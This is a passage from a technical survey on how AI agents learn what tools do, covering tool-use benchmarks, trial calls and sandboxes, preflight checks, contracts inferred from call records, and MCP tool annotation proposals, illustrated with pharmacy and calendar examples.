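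Some evidence suggests that a capable model can infer missing details. In experiments by Li and colleagues, every model wrote the right two-letter language codes without any documentation. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark with real MCP servers, diagnosed about 6,900 failures by 20 models and classed 36.7% as tool-related and 63.3% as cognitive, such as misunderstanding the task or stopping before gathering enough evidence. Better descriptions can't solve the whole problem if most failures happen after the agent has reached its tools, but they might prevent some of the cognitive failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the stronger models, stopped too early in 42.8% of its diagnosed failures, and an agent that doesn't know what a source covers will struggle to tell when it has enough evidence.

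Context use is easier to reduce. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), the agent at first sees only the names of a server's tools and loads a full schema when it needs one. A long definition then takes up almost no context until the tool becomes a candidate, but the agent has to choose candidates from names alone.

### Planning from prose

Engineers in manufacturing often describe what a machine can do in an ontology or a similar formal model, which takes a lot of expert work, as OWL-S did. Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025), in *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, tried prose instead. They connected the model Claude Sonnet 4 to a laboratory production system through three MCP tools. One looked up the right spindle speed for a material and drill diameter, one drilled, and one sent a mobile robot to move the workpiece. Comments in the code explained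 each tool's purpose and constraints. The model faced four situations:

- In the standard case, it looked up the speed, drilled the workpiece and had the robot take it to the assembly station.
- When the workpiece started at a different station, it had the robot fetch the piece before drilling.
- When the user asked for a diameter that was not in the table, the lookup returned an error, and the model asked the user to choose a supported one.
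- When the user wrote "stainless steel" and the table had only "stainless", the lookup failed, and the model tried again with the shorter name.

It completed all four. When the workpiece was misplaced, it found an action that made a false precondition true, as a STRIPS planner would, but nobody had to write any logic.

The study is small, and Vieira da Silva and colleagues call it only an initial validation. They report no comparison with a formal model and no failure rate over repeated runs. More importantly, they built the tools themselves and knew the constraints. They put a limit on a single tool into a comment and a check that raises an error, and they put a rule that one tool must run after another into the text. The study therefore supports replacing formal notation with prose, but not leaving the information out. The two errors were also harmless, because both came from the lookup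 table before the drill had touched anything.

### Searching with and without metadata

Chen, Alrashed and colleagues (2026), in *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, made a more direct comparison, though with datasets instead of tools. They gave two agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same 58 short queries, such as "air quality baltimore". One agent used Google Search, and the other used Google Dataset Search, which covers about 90 million datasets that publishers have described in a standard vocabulary such as schema.org. Each agent could return up to three datasets per query. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the returned pages that the automatic scraper could process, and people graded the other 31%.

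| | Open web | Datasets with metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered | 56 of 58 | 40 of 58 |
| Datasets returned | 164 | 112 |
| Highly relevant | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| Machine-readable data | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Passed all three criteria | 28.0% | 46.4% |

To pass all three criteria, a result had to be highly relevant, offer machine-readable data, and be a registry page with a proper metadata record.

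The equal relevance scores support the case against metadata, since the agent without it could find the right subject from ordinary web pages. That agent also answered 16 more queries. Both agents found about 80 machine-readable datasets, which made up 71.4% of the 112 results from the agent with metadata and 48.7% of the 164 from the agent without it. The agent with metadata therefore returned fewer unusable pages, such as news articles about the data. A person can easily skip those, but a program that processes whatever it receives may fail on them.

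The strictest measure favours metadata partly because one of its criteria is that the page has a metadata record. The two search engines also rank results differently, and a classifier had already removed pages with invalid or misused markup from the second one. Chen and colleagues, who work at Google, recommend searching the metadata first and then the open web if nothing turns up. That seems sensible for tools as well. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that agents can use metadata well when they have it, reporting that an agent that reasoned over metadata avoided low-quality datasets 99% of the time.

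The comparison applies more to `find_interactions` than to `submit_prescription`, because an agent that picks the wrong dataset can search again, and downloading a file changes very little. Dataset metadata also describes format, origin and licence, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can guess a tool's preconditions and side effects.

### Recognising a need and acting on it

Even a complete tool definition is useless if the agent doesn't act on it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this problem by testing whether models call a tool when they need one. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it answered wrongly at least once in ten attempts without one. They offered four small open models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817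 factual questions.

The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed the calculator but didn't use it on 39.0% of them.

Cheng and colleagues then trained two simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other to predict whether it would call one. In the two models they traced, most mismatches occurred when the need classifier was right but the model did the opposite. They also used the need classifier to force or block calls on new problems, which cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches in arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the signals for needing and calling a tool were again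 almost unrelated at the point where the model produces its next word. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a similar method that reduces unnecessary calls.

It is generous to say that the models "know" when they need a tool, because researchers use a trained classifier to extract that signal. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers matched the actual need poorly. Still, a longer description of the calculator would hardly have helped, because nothing suggests that the models misunderstood what a calculator does. The study supports the view that descriptions aren't the main problem for small models with two very familiar tools, but it doesn't address unfamiliar tools.

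In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a model *needs* help, which depends on the model and the task, from whether a call will be *useful*, which also depends on the tool. They could predict need fairly well from a model's internal activations, but they couldn't reliably predict usefulness, and adding the tool's description did not consistently improve the prediction. On one task, which was to describe people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose. Picking the better answer to each question afterwards would have given 0.94, though some of that gain is luck, since taking the better of two varying answers usually raises the average score. An agent can't learn from a search engine's description whether today's results for a particular name will be good. No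 publisher could supply that information, so the agent has to call the tool to find out.

Agents may also ignore information they have just read. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) added a command to AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and documented that it "returns the complete solution to this task". Agents saw this in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. They might have avoided it because using it could count as cheating. But instructions to explore before acting also improved results on the original benchmarks, by about 2.6% on average, which suggests that agents were overlooking useful information there too.

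### When does a trial call pay?

If an agent can't judge a tool from its definition, it can call the tool and see. Let *p* be the probability that the tool fits the task, *V* the value of success, and *L* the cost of a wrong call. If not calling is worth nothing, the expected value of calling is:

```
p × V − (1 − p) × L
```

Calling the tool is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. The figures below are invented and assume that *p* is 0.9 and *V* is 1.

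| | Wrong call costs 5 | Wrong call costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Calling without knowing whether the tool fits | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Best choice without knowing | Call: 0.4 | Don't call: 0 |
| Knowing in advance | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Value of knowing in advance | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An agent that knew in advance whether the tool fits would call it only in the 90% of cases where it does and would lose nothing to mistakes, so its expected gain is 0.9 in both columns. The value of the information is the difference between 0.9 and the best expected gain without it. When a mistake would cause a large loss, a cautious agent avoids that loss by not calling, but it also gives up a tool that would probably have worked.

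The agent's estimate of *p* must be quite accurate. When a wrong call carries a penalty of 20, calling is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 95.2%, so an agent that is 90% sure should not call and one that is 96% sure should. It would be unwise to rely on a model to tell these cases apart, given how poorly Wu and colleagues could predict usefulness. The agent can't easily correct its estimate from experience either, because, as *ToolGate* (2026) notes, each run shows what happened with the call or without it, but never both.

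A trial call can also be worthwhile when the agent has several tasks. Suppose it has three identical tasks, a wrong call has a value of −20, and the agent would notice a failure after the first call and stop. Trying the tool is then worth 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 20, or 0.7, although a single call had a negative value. But this calculation ignores that the harm and the benefit can fall on different people. If the tool is `submit_prescription`, a mistake on the first call harms the first patient, while later patients benefit from the trial.

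A sandbox, meaning an isolated copy of the system, avoids this problem if it exposes the faults that matter. Suppose a sandbox trial carries no penalty and never rejects a suitable tool, but catches only half of the unsuitable ones. If the penalty for a wrong call is still 20, a real call after a successful trial is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 20, or −0.1, so the agent still shouldn't make it. The trial would have to catch more than 55% of unsuitable tools to make the call worthwhile.

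### What can a trial call reveal?

The pharmacy tools show which faults a trial is likely to expose.

| Missing information | What a trial may show | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The server rejects "20mg" without a space | Whether "20 mg" is a single dose or a daily total |
| Preconditions | The patient is not registered | Nobody has checked the patient's allergies |
| Effects | The server replies "submitted" | The insurer gets a bill |
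| Coverage | A well-known herbal interaction is missing | Which other interactions are missing |
| Meaning | The results have a field called "severity" | What counts as severe |

Trial calls are best at revealing formats and conditions that the server checks, though an error may mention only the first condition that failed. A successful call shows that every enforced condition was met at that moment, but not what those conditions were. If the agent tested `submit_prescription` with a registered patient and an approved dose, it wouldn't learn that either was required. One call can't narrow this down, but many recorded calls can, and some researchers derive contracts from them.

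A call's effects are harder to see, because the caller receives only what the server returns. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) describes a method for simulated tools in which one model makes test calls and a second compares the environment's internal state before and after each call. The second model could detect a cancelled prescription that the reply didn't mention. An ordinary caller can't inspect a pharmacy's or an insurer's database this way.

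An agent can test a tool's coverage with a question whose answer it already knows. If `find_interactions` returns nothing for warfarin and St John's wort, a well-documented interaction with a herbal remedy, the agent learns not to trust an empty list for herbal remedies. If the tool returns the interaction, the agent learns only that the database contains one well-known case, and it would still be unsafe to assume that an empty list for a rarer remedy means there is no interaction.

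More calls may not show what a term means either. An agent could look up a hundred pairs of drugs and find that the tool labels some interactions "severe". It could guess the rule from those results, but other rules might fit them too, and the publisher could change the rule at any time.

### Agents that learn tools by exploring them

Recent experiments show that exploration helps most with formats. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, give the example of a file tool whose documentation lists `open(path)` and `read(handle)` but doesn't explain what a handle looks like. An agent calls `read` with the file's name, gets an error, and may repeat the mistake in every new task. In their method, the model tries out a set of tools in a sandbox before any real work and stores the raw responses. During a task, it sees up to three short excerpts from those responses at each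 step.

They tested this on 800 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.75% of them, up from 41.75%, and used only 9% more tokens, including those spent on exploration. In three further pairs of runs, the average gain was 6.3 points. Stronger models gained less (4.5 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.6 for Qwen3.5-397B), which would make sense if they could already guess more of what the documentation left out.

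The gain depended on the responses. When Mao and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same calls without them, it did no better than with no examples. Exploring at random, without first choosing what to test, kept 83% of the gain. But exploration was not clearly better than good documentation. EasyTool, which rewrites the existing documentation more concisely without calling the tools, reached 48.4%, and the difference from exploration's 49.75% was not statistically significant. EasyTool did, however, use about twice as many tokens as the agent with no help. The excerpts turned 121 failures into successes, but they could also mislead the model, and turned 58 successes into failures.

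Trying a tool recovers less when the missing information is about its quality. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) removed documentation from tools and had GPT-5 rewrite it after trying them. For simple functions, such as finding the area of a polygon, they first hid the function names and all information about the arguments. GPT-5 solved none of the tasks because it kept calling the functions with no arguments. After a few rounds of trying the functions and revising the documentation, it solved 86%, compared with 95% when it had the full documentation from the start.

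They also gave GPT-5 three chess engines of different strengths, all of which took the same input and returned a legal move. With full documentation, GPT-5 chose the strongest engine every time. Without it, GPT-5 did so 24.9% of the time, and learning from 200 practice examples raised that only to 29.1%. This measure is somewhat harsh, because a weaker engine may be good enough against a weak opponent. The practice examples also raised the agent's chess rating from 1572 to 1756, still far below the 2341 it achieved with documentation. A publisher could have stated an engine's strength in one sentence. The engines resemble two drug databases that both return well-formed lists when only one of them is complete.

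Hallinan and colleagues used a model from 2025, and current models may learn faster. A better model would still need a safe place to practise. Mao and colleagues start each exploration from a fresh sandbox and note that changes to a tool's behaviour require new exploration. Few publishers of a tool like `submit_prescription` would let strangers practise on the live system. A test copy probably wouldn't be connected to a real insurer, so practising on it might never reveal the bill.

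### Dry runs and preflight checks

A preflight check tests a proposed call without executing it. *StateMirror* (2026) does this for coding agents by comparing a call's assumptions with the files and tools actually present. In one example, an agent writes `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file. The tool treats the argument after the search term as a file name, so it would look for a file called "100". The checker finds that no such file exists and can report the problem before the search runs.

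*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how well such checks work on 9,930 commands for 482 command-line programs. The checker looked for broken syntax, programs that weren't installed, and options that the program didn't have. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, and a check typically took under three milliseconds. Every false alarm involved a real option that was missing from the list the checker had extracted from the program's help pages, so incomplete documentation affects automatic checkers as well as models. The checks on syntax and installed programs, which did not depend on those pages, caught half of the errors with no false alarms.

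Althoubi also tested edits to code and found that the form of a request can determine whether a mistake is visible. When an agent identified the place to edit by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit corrupted the file without an error in 99.1% of cases. If the agent instead quotes the text it wants to replace and the match must be exact, the edit fails cleanly when the file has changed. Similarly, if `submit_prescription` required the caller to state the patient's current dose, the server could reject an order from an agent with outdated information.

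Preflight checks need access to the relevant facts and rules. *StateMirror* can inspect the agent's files, but an agent's client can't inspect a pharmacy's approvals. *SimCRAFT* (2026) describes a mock system that checks calls to satellite-imaging tools without processing any images. It rejects a calculation that needs near-infrared data if the chosen image has none, but only because someone gave it that rule. The researchers built it to produce training data because running the real software would have been too expensive. Passing a check also doesn't show that the action is a good idea. Althoubi's checker tests whether a command is valid, and a valid command can delete the wrong folder.

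An agent can also use a model to predict the result. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that, before clicking "Purchase", uses a model to predict the next page and changes its plan if the predicted page shows an unintended charge. This takes little compute and may catch careless mistakes. But the prediction is another inference from the same incomplete information, so it will include the insurer's bill only if the model can already infer that there may be one.

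The most informative option is a dry run on the server, which could reply that the order would cancel the patient's 3 mg prescription and send a bill to the insurer. The pharmacy can produce the cancellation warning by running its real code and then undoing the changes to its own database. It can't undo a message the insurer has already received, so a developer has to write the billing warning by hand. A developer who left the bill out of the description could easily leave it out of the dry run too.

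## Can preconditions and effects be learned from documentation and past calls?

A tool's documentation and records of earlier calls may contain evidence of its preconditions and effects even when the publisher leaves them out of its description. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer use a language model to turn this evidence into a contract for each tool. A program then uses the contracts to decide which tools an agent sees at each step.

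### From evidence to contract

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers collect the evidence about a tool. This can include its name, description text, schemas, longer documentation and call records. Each record contains the state before the call, the arguments, whether the call succeeded, its output and the state afterwards.
2. A language model reads the evidence and fills in the state the tool requires, the state it produces, a risk label such as low, medium or high, and optionally a cost.
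3. A program translates the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, so that "event identifier" becomes `event_id`. The filter compares terms exactly and would otherwise treat the two as unrelated.
4. The program removes duplicates and rejects malformed contracts and terms outside the vocabulary.

The contract for a tool that changes calendar events could look like this:

```
update_event

Requires:   event_id, new_time
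Produces:   event_updated
Risk:       high
```

The state is a list of what the agent has or has done so far. If it includes `event_id`, the agent has an event's identifier.

### How the filter uses contracts

The filter comes from a companion paper, *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), whose premise is that a tool can be relevant to a request and still be the wrong one to call next. In the paper's model, a tool can run if the current state includes everything the tool requires, and the call adds whatever the tool produces to the state. The filter looks for the shortest sequence of tools that leads to a state containing the goal. It shows the agent only the first tool in that sequence, and searches again after the call.

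In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The initial state is `date`, `event_description` and `new_time`, and the goal is `event_updated`.

1. `update_event` can't run yet because the agent has no `event_id`.
2. `search_events` can run, and it produces `event_id`.
3. `update_event` could then run and would produce `event_updated`, so the shortest sequence is a search followed by an update.

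The agent therefore sees only `search_events` at first and only `update_event` after that. It never sees `delete_event`, so it can't delete the appointment by mistake.

### A list of events or an event identifier

Several models wrote the wrong contract for a calendar search tool like this one. Its documentation described the result as a list of events, so they put a list of events in the contract, but the next tool needed an event identifier. With that contract, the filter can't connect the search to an `event_id`. If no other tool produces one, the filter finds no route to the goal and shows the agent nothing. If the contract for `create_event` includes `event_id`, the filter might find a worse route that creates a second appointment and updates that one.

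The documentation was accurate, and an agent that could see both tools would probably have taken the identifier from the list. The failure came from the filter, which matches exact terms. A call record solves the problem because it shows that `event_id` is absent from the state before the search and present afterwards.

Even with the correct contract, the filter tracks only whether the agent has an `event_id`. If there are two dentist appointments tomorrow, the agent still has to work out which one the user meant.

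### The results

Babu and Iyer tested the method on 100 invented tools with hand-written contracts. Some of the tools handled calendars, email and files, and others were distractors. They first compared the models' contracts with the hand-written ones, scoring preconditions and effects from 0 to 1 and penalising both missing and extra items.

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Risk labels correct |
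|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% |
| The above and schemas | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% |
| The above and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% |

The precondition score probably jumped because a precondition in this benchmark is usually an input that the tool needs, and the input schema already lists the required inputs. The benchmark therefore hardly tests conditions outside the arguments, such as a prescriber's approval.

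The effect score fell as the evidence grew, probably because of cases like the calendar search. Babu and Iyer accept that it is reasonable to say a search tool produces a list, an identifier or both, so the score partly measures whether a model chose the benchmark's wording. The risk labels were wrong about a third of the time even with full documentation, too often for a client to rely on them when deciding which calls need human approval.

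Adding call records to the documentation gave the best contracts. With both, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on preconditions and 0.98 on effects.

The second test covered the 283 decision steps in the correct solutions to 102 tasks. With contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the filter showed the right next tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8% and only a wrong tool in the rest. With contracts based on call records, it showed the right tool in every step. The results also depended on which model wrote the contracts. With those that Llama 3.3 wrote from documentation, the filter showed a wrong tool in 39.6% of steps.

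Finally, four models attempted the 102 tasks with different sets of visible tools.

| Tools shown | Average number visible | Task success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 0.775 | 26,172 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 0.620 | 4,482 |
| Every tool that can run | 5.7 | 0.620 | 4,648 |
| Filter with learned contracts | 1 | 0.980 | 2,528 |
| Filter with hand-written contracts | 1 | 0.990 | 2,532 |

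The difference between 0.980 and 0.990 is four runs out of 408, all by Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is probably due to chance, because both sets of contracts lead the filter to the same tool at every step of a correct solution. The poor results with five or six visible tools show that a shorter menu doesn't help if it leaves out the right tool or includes the wrong ones.

### What the simulation makes easy

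The perfect score with call records is easier to reach because the benchmark simulates its tools. After a successful call, the benchmark adds the effects from the tool's hand-written contract to the state, and the record includes the state before and after. A few lines of ordinary code could recover most of the effects by subtracting the earlier state from the later one. A real calendar's log would instead contain a block of data with an identifier somewhere inside it, and somebody would have to decide that this identifier counts as `event_id`.

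The records also come mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks. *Contract2Tool* doesn't mention keeping those tasks separate from the test tasks, so they probably overlap. The overlap matters less than it would for a model that memorises answers, because a search produces an identifier in any task. But the experiment can't show how well the contracts would work for a task that uses a tool in a new way.

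Task success is weak evidence of the agent's judgement, because the filter leaves it only one tool to call. The simulator also appears to return the same prepared output for a given task and tool, whatever the arguments are. If so, a model could succeed by making any valid call to that tool. Babu and Iyer left a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, out of the averages because it failed nearly every task even with hand-written contracts, probably because its tool calls weren't compatible with the test system.

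The comparison with 100 visible tools may also be unfair to the agents. A run fails if the model calls a tool for which the researchers prepared no output in that task, whereas a real tool, such as a calendar, would return something and the agent could carry on. Babu and Iyer used the same kind of test in *ToolChoiceConfusion* and counted any departure from one intended sequence as a wrong call. Nova 2 Lite made 1.1 wrong calls per task with all the tools visible but still completed every task, which means many of those calls must have been harmless.

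Stronger models had little to gain from the filter in that experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools visible, while the filter raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate from 0.48 to 0.94. All four models are well behind the current best. The filter saved tokens for every model. However, showing the whole sequence of tools, 1.9 on average, gave the same success rate of 0.99 as showing only the next one. A developer could therefore use contracts to shorten the list of tools and still leave the agent some choice.

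The filter also requires a goal as input. In *GIST-CMTF*, Babu and Shukla (2026) had models infer the goal from requests such as "handle my dentist appointment", which could mean moving the appointment or cancelling it. On 120 tasks, agents using a filter that always accepted the most likely goal averaged 80.1% success across seven models and pursued the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did better with all 32 tools visible (97.5%) than with that filter (88.3%). When the filter could instead have the agent ask the user a question, average success rose to 97.0%, and Opus 4.8 completed every task.

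Contracts of this kind also describe side effects poorly. A call can only add to the state, so they have no equivalent of the delete list in STRIPS. The contract for `submit_prescription` could include `order_sent`, but it couldn't express that the patient's earlier prescription is no longer active. It could include the insurer's bill only if whoever wrote the vocabulary had thought to add a term for it.

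These experiments also don't show how much damage a bad contract does. In a later benchmark, *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), the success rate rose from 32.1% with all tools to 85.7% with the filter. *ToolMenuBench* proposes testing incomplete and corrupted contracts as an extension, but reports no such tests.

### What successful calls cannot settle

Planning researchers have studied the same problem with more general records. Suppose the pharmacy has three records of successful calls to `submit_prescription`. (They are invented.)

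| Call | True before the call | New after the call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registered, approved, checked, insured | Order sent |
| 2 | Registered, approved, insured | Order sent |
| 3 | Registered, approved, checked, insured | Order sent |

Call 2 succeeded without "checked", so a learner can rule it out as a precondition. "Registered", "approved" and "insured" were true before every call, but that doesn't show that all three are necessary. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) notes that an action might have no preconditions at all, even if some fact was true every time the action was taken.

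A cautious learner keeps every condition that it can't rule out. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) proves what follows from this, under an assumption about how an action's parameters refer to objects. If *pre* and *eff* are the learned preconditions and effects of an action *A*, and the starred versions are the true ones, then:

```
pre*(A) ⊆ pre(A)        no true precondition is missing
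eff(A)  ⊆ eff*(A)       no learned effect is false
```

The learned contract may include unnecessary preconditions and lack some effects. An effect is missing only if it was already true before every recorded call. For example, if every patient in the records already had a file at the pharmacy, no learner could tell from those records that the call opens a file for a new patient. A plan that follows the contract will still work, because the cautious learner also treats having a file as a precondition.

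This guarantee is useful, but it has two problems for agents' tools. The first is that an overly cautious contract can prevent its own correction. If the pharmacy also accepts uninsured patients, one successful call for such a patient would correct the contract. But a filter that uses the contract hides the tool for those patients, so the call is never made.

The second is more serious. The proof concerns the conditions an action needs in order to work, but other preconditions determine whether a call is appropriate. The learner dropped "checked" because one agent skipped the interaction check and the server accepted the order anyway. If another agent submits an unapproved dose and the server accepts that too, the learner will also drop "approved" from the contract. Whenever a call succeeds without meeting a condition that only the caller can check, the learner drops that condition. Failed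 calls can't restore it, because the server never rejects a call for breaking it.

Records can also reveal regularities in results. *MASTOR* (2026) describes AGORA+, a program that examines requests and replies from real web APIs for patterns such as limits on values and consistent relations between fields. Such a program might find that a calendar search has never returned more than five events, which would suggest an unpublished cap. But the same pattern would appear if no search had yet had more than five matches. *SATORI* (2025) identifies this as the main limitation of AGORA+, since records that lack variety or contain faulty replies can produce wrong or incomplete rules.

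### Tests on separate tasks

Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, kept the tasks that supplied their call records apart from the test tasks. They had a model write documentation from successful calls and gave it to an agent in place of the original. The tools belonged to three simulated workplaces: WorkBench (office software), τ-bench (a shop's customer service) and CRMArena (customer records). These are the success rates for the model o3-mini with five recorded calls per tool:

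| What the agent had | WorkBench | τ-bench | CRMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 24.2% | 78.6% | 72.1% |
| Documentation written from calls | 28.9% | 10.4% | 52.3% |
| The same, with example calls attached | 32.6% | 41.0% | 60.5% |
| The recorded calls themselves | 41.5% | 48.5% | 69.2% |

The generated documentation left out information that was present in the calls. In τ-bench, an order number must begin with "#". None of the generated documents mentioned this, and the error for a missing "#" was "Order not found", which points to the wrong cause. When a model drew lessons from an agent's own practice, two of the trials produced guidelines telling the agent to remove the "#". Adding the correct rule by hand raised success from 10% to 49%.

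The documentation generated for WorkBench often included superfluous preconditions. It described two optional time limits as required, and did so more often when the model had seen more examples. Success fell from 28.9% with five calls per tool to 24.7% with 35. More recorded calls help only if they vary. Patel and colleagues also suspect that the recorded calls worked well partly because the test tasks resembled the earlier ones. They used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably write better documentation, but they couldn't learn from the calls that a parameter is optional if every call includes it.

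Documentation alone was a weak guide to how tools connect. *In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of two software developers on whether one API's output could supply another's input. GPT-4.1 agreed with the developers on 70.0% of test pairs from a collection of real APIs and 47.7% from AppWorld's simulated apps, where guessing would give 33%. Adding predicted connections to the tool documentation raised GPT-4o's success on simulated airline tasks from 50% to 60%, or five more tasks out of 50. Before the change, the agent entered a flight's departure date as a passenger's date of birth. Once the documentation named the tool that supplies the date of birth, the agent called that tool first.

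*GOAT* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2025) checks such connections by running them. A model proposes that one tool's output can fill another's input, and the system then calls both tools to see whether the combination works. This removes connections that look plausible but fail when run. But Lee and colleagues object that a successful call doesn't prove the connection makes sense. In one of their examples, a tool that searches for friends could supply the email address for a password reset, which should use the user's own address. Checking by execution also requires trial calls, which are risky for a tool like `submit_prescription`.

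*The Menu Is an Execution Prior* (Yan, Lin and Wang, 2026) is the largest test of learning from past calls. It uses ToolBench, a library of more than 16,000 APIs. The problem is similar to the one in the calendar example. If a user wants a receipt by email, the sending tool matches the request, but the agent first needs tools that find the order, create the receipt and look up the customer's address. The method learns from successful sequences which tools tend to precede others, and combines this with the inputs and outputs in the tools' schemas. It then shows the agent an ordered menu of 32 tools.

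On 304 separate tasks, the menu contained every tool in the reference solution 51.0% of the time with schemas alone and 70.4% with past sequences added. Altering one step in half of those sequences lowered the figure by only one percentage point. The agent completed 273 tasks with this menu and 224 with ToolBench's own. This is better evidence that past calls can help than the one-tool experiments provide, because the agent still had to choose among tools.

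The size of the benefit depends on the grader, however. On 50 harder tasks, the original grader, GPT-3.5, passed 70% of the attempts with the new menu and 54% with the best alternative. GPT-5.5 graded the same attempts and passed 34% and 30%, a difference of two tasks. The method learns order and data flow but can't represent side effects or permissions. If agents usually look up a customer before sending a receipt, it can't distinguish a necessary lookup from a habit.

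The relation weights learned from ToolBench hardly carried over to unfamiliar tools. When Yan and colleagues applied them to a different library without using any of that library's call records, the menu contained the full solution for 25.4% of tasks, against 24.7% for an ordinary search by meaning. A newly published tool has no call records, so an agent deciding whether to make the first call has to rely on what the publisher wrote.

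## What do current standards and proposals add to tool definitions?

The MCP specification has included its four behavioural hints since March 2025. MCP's March 2026 blog post matches each hint to a decision a client has to make. The table adds the values an honest publisher would choose for the pharmacy tools, assuming that `find_interactions` searches the server's own database and that `submit_prescription` replaces the old order and contacts a pharmacy and an insurer.

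| Hint | Default | `find_interactions` | `submit_prescription` | The client's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | true | false | Whether to skip the confirmation box |
| `destructiveHint` | true | Not applicable | true | Whether to show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Not applicable | false | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | true | false | true | Whether to check the output for untrusted content |

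All four values for `submit_prescription` match the defaults, so setting them explicitly gives a client that follows the specification no new information. In effect, a publisher can only use the hints to tell such a client to be less careful. That is useful for `find_interactions`, because the client can stop asking the user to confirm every lookup, but only if it has some reason to believe the hint. An explicit warning on `submit_prescription` can still help with clients that don't apply the cautious defaults, and Model Context Protocol reports that clients vary in this.

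Clients were making little use of the annotations in March. They used them most often for confirmation prompts, but no client showed the annotations in those prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on. Demand for annotations is also split. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has.

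Even with every hint filled in, an agent could not determine that a prescriber must approve the dose or whether the interaction database covers herbal remedies.

### An open world is not an open-world assumption

The name `openWorldHint` is easy to misread on that last point. According to Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable*, a documentation page for the official PHP library, the hint indicates whether a tool may interact with external entities. A web search tool is open, and a tool that reads the agent's own memory is closed. The documentation for the official C# library describes a closed tool's domain as "closed and well-defined", which a reader could easily take to mean that its records are complete.

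The hint doesn't indicate whether a tool's data is complete. `find_interactions` searches a local database, so its hint is false, but an empty list doesn't show that two drugs are safe together. The hint would be true for a tool that searches a government's company register over the internet, yet an empty result there is good evidence that the company isn't registered, because being registered means being on that list. An agent that used the hint to decide when to make the closed-world assumption would wrongly infer that the drugs are safe together and needlessly doubt that the company is unregistered.

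The hint is also vague about what counts as "external". Model Context Protocol notes that the word might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

### What happened to the proposals of March 2026

People who want to change MCP write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that the protocol's maintainers review. The March post listed five SEPs that would add annotations or something similar.

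| SEP | Subject | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Trust and sensitivity | Draft |
| 1984 | Comprehensive annotations for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| 1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal |
| 1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal |
| 1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal |

As of 28 November, none of the five proposals appeared in Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, and the July revision did not change the annotations. Some of the five may no longer be active, because under the current guidelines a proposal with no sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant, though its author can revive it by finding one. The three proposals for single hints had not reached draft status in March.

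SEP-1913 grew out of problems GitHub and OpenAI had running MCP in production. It would label a tool's results as well as its definition. According to a discussion page for a related proposal, Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, the labels mark results as sensitive, private or possibly malicious and record where they came from. The labels would stay with the data through later calls, and a search tool could label each result separately. If an agent looked up P17's medication list, the client could use the private label to stop a later call from sending the list to an outside website. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811, a member of the group working on annotations, has submitted the beginnings of a library for SEP-1913. The proposal also covers where data goes and how severe a call's outcome is.

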